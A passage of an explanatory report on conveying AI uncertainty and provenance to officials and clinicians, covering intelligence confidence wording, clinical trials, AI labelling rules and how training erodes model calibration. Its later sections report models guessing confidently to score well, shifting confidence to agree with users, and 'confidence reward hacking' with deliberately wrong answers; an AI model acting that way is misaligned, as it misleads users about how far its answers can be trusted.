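| Reader | What reaches them | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | Score, test results, make-up of the test set | The score is calibrated where half the accounts are foreign-run |
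| Analyst | The same, plus an estimate that 5% of accounts are foreign-run | The chance is about 19% |
| Minister | "Highly unlikely", with low analytical confidence and the reason for it | Do not act on the score alone, and find out how common such accounts are |

Low analytical confidence is right because the judgement depends heavily on the 5% figure. The chance would be 34% ("unlikely") if the true share were 10%, and 60% ("likely") if it were 25%. A good statement of confidence would include a sentence explaining this, such as "This judgement would change to 'likely' if foreign-run accounts made up more than about a fifth of the total."

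The example also supports the officials' demand for corroboration. Suppose investigators trace a payment of a kind that is 20 times as common among foreign-run accounts as among genuine ones, and is unrelated to anything the classifier measures. The odds rise from 41:171 to 820:171, a probability of 83%. This would justify the phrase "highly likely", which the score alone could not.

Under the Turing proposal, the analyst remains responsible for weighing the model's limitations, so a careful analyst would catch the mistake. But the analyst can correct it only if they know the make-up of the test set, as well as the score and an accuracy figure.

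### Layers, briefings and accreditation

Hughes and colleagues recommend presenting the detail in layers. The assessment itself should be clear to a reader with no technical background, and a technical annex should be available on request. Officials with technical expertise could then look up the error rates without the briefing having to present them to everyone. One interviewee said that too much detail about an AI tool can also distort a decision by leading officials to give that tool more weight than other sources. The researchers say that whether officials need to know AI was used at all depends on how much the judgement relies on it.

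An annex doesn't help readers who don't know to ask for it. Only a minority in the exercise asked for technical detail, and in the survey by Warren and colleagues, asking a chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways of checking an answer. With the 0.82 score, the minister would have no reason to suspect that the share of foreign-run accounts mattered. Any caveat that could reverse the decision therefore belongs in the first layer, even if it comes from a technical detail. The test set's size and the model's design can go in the annex.

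The researchers also propose that government scientists give short, optional briefings on the main limitations of AI-based intelligence immediately before high-stakes meetings that depend on it. Participants in the exercise considered it essential to have a technical expert in the room. Decision makers and their staff would also get basic training. The researchers cite evidence heard by the UK's Covid-19 inquiry that Boris Johnson, as prime minister, struggled with key terms, statistics and charts during the pandemic. A briefing can't make up for years without practice in statistics, but it can correct a specific misunderstanding before an official acts on it.

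Finally, they call for a formal accreditation programme. A central scheme would check that an AI system meets minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and has a record of its known biases. Each organisation would then test whether the system suits a specific problem. The local test matters more in the invented example, because an accreditor could correctly certify the classifier as 90% accurate and the analyst could still misreport the account. Foreign-run accounts are much rarer in use than in the test that produced that figure.

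### What the official guidance covers

PHIA published its guidance on explaining uncertainty in March 2025, eleven months after the Turing study. The guidance describes the Yardstick and the confidence ratings but does not mention AI, and its web page listed no update by June 2026. The public guidance therefore lacks the standard wording for AI-related caveats that the study recommended. It also has no rule for when to tell decision makers that AI contributed to a judgement. British agencies may have unpublished internal rules.

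McMahon (2024), a US government intelligence analyst, argues in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* that ODNI should update ICD 203 for AI tools and make clear that the human analyst remains responsible for the assessment. He notes that the directive does not explicitly address the role of technology in analysis. He also wants AI tools to separate facts from interpretation. If a surveillance team reports that a suspect drove through red lights and the wrong way down a one-way street, the tool should give those details before it suggests that the driver was trying to evade surveillance. An analyst can then judge whether the driver was being evasive or was merely lost.

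ODNI's existing standards would already cover many AI outputs, because they require analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods and to explain what causes the uncertainty in a major judgement. An untested classifier is an unreliable source by that standard. However, the directive does not give analysts a way to turn error rates into a likelihood, and the mistake with the 0.82 occurred at that step.

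### Clinicians who see an AI's uncertainty

Physicians want some of the same things as the officials. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, they asked for information on error rates and false positives, and for proper clinical validation. One radiologist complained that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". Several clinical studies have measured what happens when the software shows its uncertainty, which the Turing exercise did not do.

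*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 30 American pharmacists. Each pharmacist compared photographs of filled medicine bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected each bottle, checking 100 alone and 100 with an AI. The AI showed half the pharmacists only whether the pills matched on imprint, colour, shape and score (the groove for splitting a tablet). The others also saw a histogram of 50 probabilities that the model generated for each image, where a wider spread meant less agreement among its repeated predictions. A companion study, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, notes that both AI groups saw the same medicines.

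The table shows the share of correct decisions for each kind of advice. The no-AI column gives pharmacists' accuracy on wrongly filled and correctly filled bottles in general.

| AI's advice | Bottles | No AI | AI only | AI with histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly rejects a wrong drug | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Rightly accepts the correct drug | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrongly accepts a wrong drug | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
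| Wrongly rejects the correct drug | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All bottles | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty display acted as a safeguard when the AI approved a wrong drug, but the evidence for this is weak. The AI made this error on only two bottles in each set, so each group of 15 pharmacists made 30 such decisions, and the difference between 76.7% and 83.3% is two decisions.

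The stronger finding is that pharmacists who saw the histogram rejected more bottles, both when the AI rightly advised rejection and when it rightly advised acceptance. Per 100 bottles, they let through about 1.2 wrong drugs and rejected 5.7 correct ones, compared with 2.3 and 3.5 for pharmacists who saw only the AI's advice. Overall accuracy was therefore slightly lower with the histogram, but taking the wrong drug harms a patient far more than waiting for a second check. The balance could differ in a real pharmacy, where wrongly filled bottles are much rarer than the 24% in the trial, so needless checks would make up a larger share of the errors.

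The histogram group also decided faster than both the AI-only group and pharmacists without AI, except when the AI wrongly rejected a correct drug. Age may explain part of the difference, since the pharmacists who saw the histogram were about 36 years old on average and the others about 43.

In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which clinicians correct the AI's work. Before radiotherapy for prostate cancer, a doctor outlines the prostate and rectum on a scan so that the beam hits the prostate and spares the rectum. Four experienced oncologists in Sweden edited AI outlines for 35 patients. At least four weeks later, they edited the same outlines again with a colour map that showed where ten versions of the model disagreed.

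Three of the oncologists recorded their times, which fell by 14%, 15% and 33% with the map, saving 0.7 to 2 minutes per patient. The fourth estimated seven minutes both with and without the map. Where the map showed the lowest uncertainty, the oncologists made half as many edits. Their confidence in their final outlines did not change consistently, rising for one oncologist and falling for another.

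The study did not establish whether the final outlines were more accurate. If the AI's outline was right in the low-uncertainty areas, skipping those edits saved time without making the outline less accurate. If all ten versions of the model had learned the same error from the same hospital's scans, the map would have discouraged the oncologists from correcting it. Everyone also worked without the map first, so they might have been faster in the second round anyway. The oncologists cautioned that less experienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured areas, just as programmers assumed that code without a highlight was fine.

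Neither experiment measured referrals. The pharmacists could only accept or reject a bottle, and the oncologists had to finish every outline themselves. In practice, the most useful response to an uncertain AI output is often to order another test or ask a colleague, and a trial that leaves this out can miss much of the benefit. It can also miss the unnecessary tests that uncertainty flags may lead to.

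*Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that clinicians may ignore uncertainty information that is too complex or fits badly into their work, and treat the output as simply right or wrong. It recommends different levels of detail for the laboratory specialist who reviews a genetic variant and the doctor who explains it to a patient, similar to the layered approach proposed for officials. Using counts instead of percentages may also help. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) cites an earlier experiment on skin cancer screening, which found that expressing the model's uncertainty as a frequency led people to rely on the model more appropriately and weakened their tendency to favour what they already believed.

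### Whether expertise prevents misreading

Knowing the subject helps people notice that an output is wrong, and knowing statistics helps them interpret its confidence signal. Kent's colleagues were experts on intelligence estimates and had written the phrase themselves, yet they disagreed by up to 60 percentage points about what it meant.

Medical expertise does not reliably protect clinicians from overrelying on AI either. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells while seeing an AI's predictions and uncertainty scores. They agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Some of those predictions had low uncertainty scores, which were misleading. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) tested 28 healthcare professionals on breast cancer cases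 and found that high AI confidence scores raised trust, led to overreliance and lowered diagnostic accuracy. People without medical training showed the same pattern when they saw high-confidence advice on logic puzzles.

Experience may affect how people respond to uncertainty signals. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed AI outlines on spinal scans. Showing uncertainty raised their average trust from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale and cut review time from 45 to 39 seconds. Among residents, who are still in training, trust rose from 2.8 to 3.7. Greater trust is an improvement only when the outlines are accurate, and residents are probably the least able to judge whether they are.

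In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, a 2026 study of 16 clinicians, usage logs show that senior clinicians verified the AI's output significantly more than juniors did, though the study did not test an uncertainty display. Across the whole group, the tool raised confidence in diagnoses without significantly improving their accuracy. None of these studies gave experts and novices the same confidence signal and asked both what it meant, which would directly test whether expertise reduces misreading.

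## Marking which content a machine produced

Britain's public guidance for intelligence analysts has no rule for telling a minister that AI contributed to a judgement. The American agencies have had a rule on disclosing AI's contribution since January 2025, and it calls for a provenance mark, which is a label or visual style showing that a machine produced the content. Readers can easily mistake this mark for a warning that the content is wrong, even though machine-produced content is often right and people often make mistakes too.

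### Authorship and reliability

In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-generated image showing the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster badly damaged. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains until inspectors had checked the bridge, delaying 32 services. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show how a fake can affect an operational decision. The table lists this case alongside three invented reports about the same bridge.

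| Produced by | Reliable | Unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| A person | An engineer inspects the bridge and correctly reports no damage | A passer-by mistakes a shadow for a crack and reports it |
| A machine | A well-tested sensor system correctly reports that the bridge has not moved | The posted image |

The label "made by AI" would be true of both the sensor report and the image, but it would have been far more useful on the image. A photograph is evidence of damage only if a camera recorded the scene, while the truth of the sentence "the bridge is undamaged" doesn't depend on who wrote it.

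Marking machine-written text helps a reader find errors only if machine-written and human-written passages have different error rates. Suppose a report contains 100 claims, half of them written by a model, and the reader has time to check 50. If 12% of the model's claims and 4% of the human ones are wrong, checking the model's half finds six of the eight errors, while checking at random finds about four. If both rates are 8%, the marks make no difference. If the analyst has already checked the model's passages with special care, a reader who uses the marks to choose what to check could end up checking the half with fewer errors.

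### What happens when someone copies or edits the text

A mark that is accurate when the author adds it can soon become wrong or disappear.

| Mark | Someone copies a paragraph | Someone edits the text | Someone merges it with human writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banner on the document | The banner stays behind | The banner remains, even if a person has rewritten every line | One banner covers everything, or nothing |
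| Coloured passages | The colour survives a formatted paste but not a plain-text one | New words often take on the colour around them | The boundary is clear until a sentence mixes both |
| Icon beside a passage | The icon is easily left out of the selection | The icon remains, whatever has changed | Readers may not know where the marked passage ends |
| Metadata (information stored in the file) | The new document usually lacks it | Software may update it, keep it unchanged or delete it | The new file needs a combined record |

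Merged text is the hardest to mark because a single sentence can combine human and machine writing. In one sentence, an analyst might keep a model's figures, rewrite its conclusion and add a caveat. Colouring the whole sentence would attribute the analyst's caveat to the model, and leaving it plain would hide where the figures came from. A written note is clumsier, but it lasts longer because it can be copied into an email with the text. It can also record what someone has checked, as in this example: "A language model extracted these figures from three reports, and an analyst checked them against the originals."

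### The geospatial agency's template

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery and maps for the US government, puts a standard frame around products that no human has worked on. The frame carries the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described it at a conference in June 2025.

According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the frame includes a matrix showing which steps a machine carried out. The matrix distinguishes exploitation (analysing the image) from dissemination (sending out the product). An agency spokesperson said that software fills in the details for each product. The agency would not release a picture of the template or its full wording, so the public account rests on what these two officials said.

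The matrix is more useful than a single "AI" stamp. Suppose a product reports 12 aircraft on an airfield. If a person counted them and software only distributed the result, the reader has no new reason to doubt the count. If software did the counting, the reader needs to know how often it miscounts that type of aircraft in that kind of image, but neither official mentioned an error rate.

Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to have the information so that they could "possibly ask additional questions". That works for a reader who receives a few such products and has someone to ask. But the same frame on hundreds of products doesn't help a commander choose which to question, just as 80% confidence on every answer didn't help the user of System A. Whitworth also separated the uses by risk, saying that targeting, warning and safe navigation may need a human to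 double-check the model.

### The American disclosure rule

ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends disclosure to all US intelligence agencies. They must tell people who receive intelligence data, "such as through a watermark", when the agencies' AI produced or substantially influenced it. An agency may omit the notice if operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it, so a missing notice doesn't prove that a human wrote the product.

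Another gap in the directive is that only its risk management provisions apply to AI that is free to the public, if the agency has not modified it, uses it on the same terms as everyone else and follows the law. A paragraph drafted with a free chatbot can therefore fall outside the notice rule while the same paragraph from an agency's own model falls under it, regardless of which is more reliable.

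The phrase "substantially influenced" fits the Turing Institute researchers' view that disclosure should depend on how much a judgement relies on AI, so not every use needs a label. If using a spelling checker required a label, nearly every document would have one, and readers would learn to ignore the labels.

The share of a text that a machine wrote can be a poor guide to how much the judgement in it relies on AI. Suppose a tool sorts 10,000 reports and shows an analyst the 50 it ranks as most relevant, and the analyst reads those and writes every word of the assessment. A system that colours machine-written text would mark nothing, yet the report that would have changed the conclusion may be among the 9,950 the analyst never saw. A model that corrects the grammar of the finished assessment might change every sentence without affecting the judgement. Disclosing the sorting tool is therefore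 much more important than disclosing the grammar tool.

### Citing an AI tool as a source

ODNI has a more detailed standard for open-source intelligence, which analysts produce from news, social media, commercial databases and other material that the public can see or buy. ODNI signed this standard, ICS 206-01, on 2 December 2024 and lists it in its public database (ODNI, 2025). Federal News Network reports that it replaced a non-public 2017 version and covers how to cite both classification models and generative AI.

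The standard treats an AI tool much like any other source. Pangea Research explains in a guide for open-source investigators that a citation must let the reader judge what the tool contributed and how far to trust it. For a generative model, the version and the prompt matter, since changing either can change the answer. For a model that identifies objects in images, the reader needs its accuracy rate, its training data and the confidence threshold the analyst applied. Chris Rasmussen, an adviser at ODNI, told GovCIO Media & Research in *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence* that analysts can cite an AI's judgements or scores along with how the tool arrived at them.

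A citation of this kind can cover both authorship and reliability, which a banner cannot, but only if the analyst fills it in well. Every source needs a short description of what affects its quality or credibility. Babel Street's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, a blog post from a company that sells data tools, quotes the standard's example for generative AI. The example names an invented platform and gives the prompt, which requests a formal report on Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*. It omits how often the platform is wrong and whether anyone checked those citations. A reader could run the same prompt and get a different report.

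Adding an accuracy rate would help, but the citation should also describe the make-up of the test set. The 0.82 score for a social media account was misleading because it lacked that description.

The standard also covers data that has passed through several organisations. If a company resells social media posts and adds its own estimate of each writer's location, the citation should identify the original source and describe the additions. Pangea Research notes that every transfer can remove context or introduce errors. This is another case of the merging problem. Unlike a coloured passage, a citation can solve it by attributing the post and the location to different sources.

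### How labels affect belief

Experiments suggest that an AI label can lower people's belief in both true and false content. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two preregistered experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants found headlines less accurate and were less willing to share them when they were labelled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. Part of the doubt came from the vagueness of the label, which participants took to mean that no human had supervised the headline.

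Labeling a message as AI-generated does not always make it less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved people's views by nearly ten percentage points on average. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how much people were persuaded or how accurate they thought the message was.

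The two results may differ because a headline gives readers little except its source to judge by, while a policy message contains arguments they can assess. Neither result suggests that labels help people find errors. A label that lowers belief in everything it marks reduces overreliance but increases underreliance.

Marking some content can also change how people see the rest. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues attached fact-checkers' warnings to some false headlines, and participants then found the false headlines without warnings more believable. Those warnings concerned accuracy, so the result may not carry over to authorship labels. But in a document that mixes human and machine writing, a reader might assume the unmarked passages were checked because a person wrote them.

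Visually marking machine-written passages would matter most in intelligence assessments and medical reports, but there appears to be no published test of it in documents that experts use. A useful test would plant equal numbers of errors in the human and machine passages, colour the machine passages for half the readers, and count the errors each group found in each kind of passage. If the colour only moved attention from one kind of passage to the other, both groups would find the same total number of errors. The British officials who questioned AI-based material harder than their usual sources give some reason to expect such a shift.

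### Trained analysts without a mark

Experts would have less need for marks if they could recognise machine-made content by looking at it. Kamali and colleagues tested this with 32 US government intelligence analysts. Each analyst judged 40 images as real or AI-generated, attended a 30-minute training session, and then judged another 40. They had no time limit and could zoom in. About half the images were real photographs and the rest were AI-generated, and many of the fakes matched a real photograph in content.

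The training was based on 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones. It covered five kinds of clue: impossible anatomy, odd styling such as waxy skin, objects that could not work, violations of physics such as inconsistent shadows, and scenes that made no cultural or historical sense. The expert warned the analysts not to rely too heavily on any one clue.

Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose by nine percentage points from a baseline of 72%, and that better recognition of real photographs drove the improvement, with a gain of 14 points. Their own published figures do not support either number. Half the analysts saw image set A before the training and set B after it, and the other half saw the sets in the opposite order. The reported effect is the second group's gain minus the first group's. If *a* and *b* are the accuracies on the two sets without training, and training adds *t*,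 that subtraction gives

$$(a+t-b)-(b+t-a)=2(a-b)$$

Both groups received training, so its effect cancels out, leaving twice the difference in difficulty between the two image sets. A sounder estimate compares trained and untrained analysts on the same set, and it can be calculated from the paper's coefficients to within small rounding errors.

| Images | Set A, untrained → trained | Set B, untrained → trained | Average gain |
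|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72% → 78% | 68% → 73% | 5.5 points |
| Real photographs | 67% → 71% | 61% → 63% | 3 points |
| AI-generated | 78% → 87% | 77% → 84% | 8 points |

On this reading the analysts improved, but by less than the paper reports, and mostly at spotting fakes. A separate analysis in the paper, which averages the two orders, fits these figures. It found that analysts became significantly better at telling the two kinds of image apart (*p* = 0.003) and shifted slightly, but not significantly, towards calling images AI-generated. A large gain mainly on real photographs would have shifted them the other way. Part of the improvement may also have come from practice, since no analyst judged the second 40 images without the training.

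After training, the analysts still took about a third of the real photographs for fakes. That would be a serious problem where fakes are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 incoming images are AI-generated. At the trained analysts' rates, they would correctly flag about 43 of them, along with about 314 genuine photographs, so only 12% of the flagged images would be fake. (Analysts who expected few fakes might flag fewer images than these did.)

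Professional experience was of limited help. Before the training, analysts with no background in digital forensics were right 63% of the time, and those with some experience about 74%. Members of the public had scored about 75% in an earlier study that used a larger pool of the same images. Detection software also makes many errors. Kamali and colleagues cite tests in which leading open-source detectors scored between 0.41 and 0.77 on F1, a score out of 1 that falls with both missed fakes and false alarms. Detectors become less accurate when an image is compressed, cropped or resized, as social media sites routinely do.

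This is a strong case for recording the origin of images when they are made, for genuine photographs as much as for fakes. A mark on AI images helps only if the maker adds it and nobody removes it, and whoever posted the bridge picture had no reason to cooperate. A record that follows a photograph from the camera would give an analyst a reason to accept it as genuine, but a genuine photograph without one would still be hard to judge.

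### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a form that software can read and detect. The mark must be as reliable and robust as is technically feasible. Tools that only assist with standard editing, or that do not substantially alter the user's input, are exempt.

Organisations that use such systems have separate duties towards the people who see the result. They must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. They must also disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The article also requires that chatbot users be told they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious.

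Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026. A later amendment gives generators already on the market extra time to add the machine-readable mark, and that period had not ended by early October 2026. The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not require an intelligence agency to mark an assessment.

In December 2025, the European Commission published the first draft of a voluntary code of practice on methods for marking AI-generated content. The draft called for providers to combine several techniques, including metadata and invisible watermarks, because no single technique is sufficient. Metadata is easy to strip from a file, whereas a watermark is part of the content and can survive in a copy that loses the metadata. The draft also proposed a common icon to label AI-generated content for the public.

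None of these duties depends on accuracy, so a correct AI-written summary of an election result may need a label that a false human-written one would not. The exception for reviewed text comes closest to a reliability rule because it allows human review instead of a label. But Article 50 sets no minimum for how thorough that review must be, and readers of an unlabelled article can't tell how long an editor spent checking it.

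## How uncertainty is lost in training, summaries and routine use

A confidence signal is as easy to lose as a provenance mark, which can disappear when someone pastes a paragraph into an email. Even without an attacker or a dishonest designer, training can make a model less likely to express doubt, a summary can leave out a qualifier, and users who have seen too many false warnings can stop reading them.

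### Why guessing scores better

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, which is better than answering "I don't know" whenever *p* is above zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who bluff in an exam that doesn't penalise mistakes.

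Penalising errors changes the incentive. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, a guess is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, so it beats "I don't know" only when

$$p-(1-p)L>0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

To make abstaining better below a chosen confidence *t*, the examiner sets *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3 points and 90% needs 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.)

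The table applies these penalties to System B, the invented system that is right on 570 of its 600 high-confidence answers and 230 of its 400 doubtful ones.

| Penalty for an error | Score if it answers all 1,000 questions | Score if it says "I don't know" to the doubtful 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 570 |
| 1 | 600 | 540 |
| 3 | 200 | 480 |
| 9 | −1,000 | 300 |

With a penalty of 1, the doubtful answers are worth giving, because 57.5% of them are correct, which is above the 50% threshold. With a penalty of 3 or more, abstaining is better. But with no penalty, a developer who taught System B to abstain would lower its score from 80% to 57%, even though users would see 170 fewer errors.

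Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as either right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, can give partial credit, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains false statements.

The argument that these tests shape models is plausible but indirect. Developers use test scores to choose training data and methods, so a model can be optimised for a test without training on it. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than its GPT-5-mini, but gets more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains. OpenAI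 released GPT-5-mini anyway, so accuracy scores don't fully determine what developers release.

The same paper tested a simple safeguard on four models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, which would look worse on a leaderboard. But with a one-point penalty for each error, its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Without the safeguard, telling GPT-5 how its answers would be scored raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.18.

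Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 guessed too often, even when told about the penalties for wrong answers. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. Newer models have since replaced all four.

### What training does to calibration

A model's token probabilities are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues show why pretraining favours calibration. If a model gave too much probability to the texts it rated as likely, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, so training tends to correct the error. They also reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which show that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining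 but less so after reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to get a higher reward. In preference training, people compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which ones they prefer, and its predictions become the reward. *Calibrating the Evaluator* (2026) reports that Leng and colleagues found that these reward models favour confident responses. A model can therefore get a higher reward by dropping "I'm not sure", without getting any more answers right. Leng and colleagues calibrated the reward model during training, which reduced the language model's calibration error without lowering its accuracy.

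Training a model for conversation can also change how confident it is in an answer without making the answer more likely to be right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which models were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. It also warns that preference training can lead models to adjust their confidence to agree with the user.

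When training models on mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, developers often reward only correctness, which gives the model no reward for lowering its confidence in a wrong answer. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, this way. The model's accuracy on competition problems improved, but a measure of its overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

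### Rewarding calibrated confidence

One remedy is to reward the model for its stated confidence as well as its answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and a confidence *q*, and used the reward

$$R = y-(q-y)^2$$

where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier penalty. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, and it is then *p*². An answer that is 57.5% likely to be right earns 0.33 on average if the model states 57.5%, but only 0.15 if it claims 100%.

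The model might also learn to give an answer that is certainly wrong and state 0% confidence, because that answer is perfectly calibrated. Under this rule, doing so earns zero, less than any honest attempt with some chance of success. But if a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier penalty, the honest 57.5% answer earns about −0.11, less than the zero earned by the deliberate error. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this "confidence reward hacking", shows that it can happen on practical datasets, and sets out conditions that prevent it.

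Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets.

| Training | Similar questions: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other question sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
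|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on similar questions but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. It also made the model's confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model trained only for correctness had a calibration error of 0.37, equal to its share of wrong answers, which suggests that its stated confidence was close to 100% almost every time.

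Damani and colleagues say that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but their results support this only on question sets unlike the training data, where calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. On questions similar to the training data, the error fell because accuracy rose more than confidence did. Rewarding calibration helped less on the unfamiliar questions, where the error was 0.21.

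Calibration may reduce accuracy more in other cases. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports that existing calibration methods lowered accuracy in its tests. *RL-ARC* (2026) tries to avoid this by using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as its confidence in the final answer.

Developers can also correct the wording after training. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) rewrites answers so that their hedges match a separate confidence estimate. In one test with Mistral-7B, another small model, this cut the calibration error of the wording from 0.239 to between 0.109 and 0.120, depending on the estimate used. A simpler method of hedging answers produced an error of 0.251, so adding hedges without a good confidence estimate did not help. Language models, not people, judged how confident the wording sounded.

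### The decline of medical disclaimers

Updates to a product can also remove warnings that its users are used to seeing. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer, such as "I am an AI" or "I am not qualified to give medical advice", fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for those from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

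The yearly averages cover different sets of models, and the 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. But the rate also fell among OpenAI's models alone, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. On 500 mammograms, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o included a disclaimer 11.7% of the time, the August version did so 1.7% of the time, and the November version never did.

Sharma and colleagues report that the overall rate of disclaimers on medical images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure does not match their own breakdown. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash added disclaimers to 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Even with the other three models at or near zero, the average for 2025 is about 10%, so the rate seems to have fallen by about half.

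The researchers could not tell whether training, a deliberate policy or something else caused the decline. They accessed the models through programming interfaces, so the count leaves out any standing notice a chatbot app displays around the answer. They ran the tests between February and April 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

Users learn little from a generic disclaimer about whether a particular answer is right. "I am not a doctor" is true of a chatbot whether it gives the correct dose of a drug or five times that dose. In 2022, disclaimers appeared on 80.7% of answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where a wrong answer can also be dangerous. Their use seems to have depended more on the topic than on the chance of error, though Sharma and colleagues did not test whether wrong answers carried disclaimers more often.

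Such a notice can still prompt people to reconsider, though in Bo and colleagues' experiment it helped with only one of the two tasks. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, which at least gives the user a next step. If that advice replaced "I am an AI", users may have lost little. A more useful replacement would be a statement of uncertainty about the particular answer, such as "I am unsure of this dose, so check it with a pharmacist."

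### How summaries broaden claims

A summary may leave out a qualifier that the original text rightly included. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. They looked for three changes that make a claim broader: dropping a limit on whom it covers, moving a result from past to present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

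One trial found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. It found no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group and omitted both the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of their summaries, had at least one broad conclusion. Some models also received a prompt telling them not to introduce inaccuracies.

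| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
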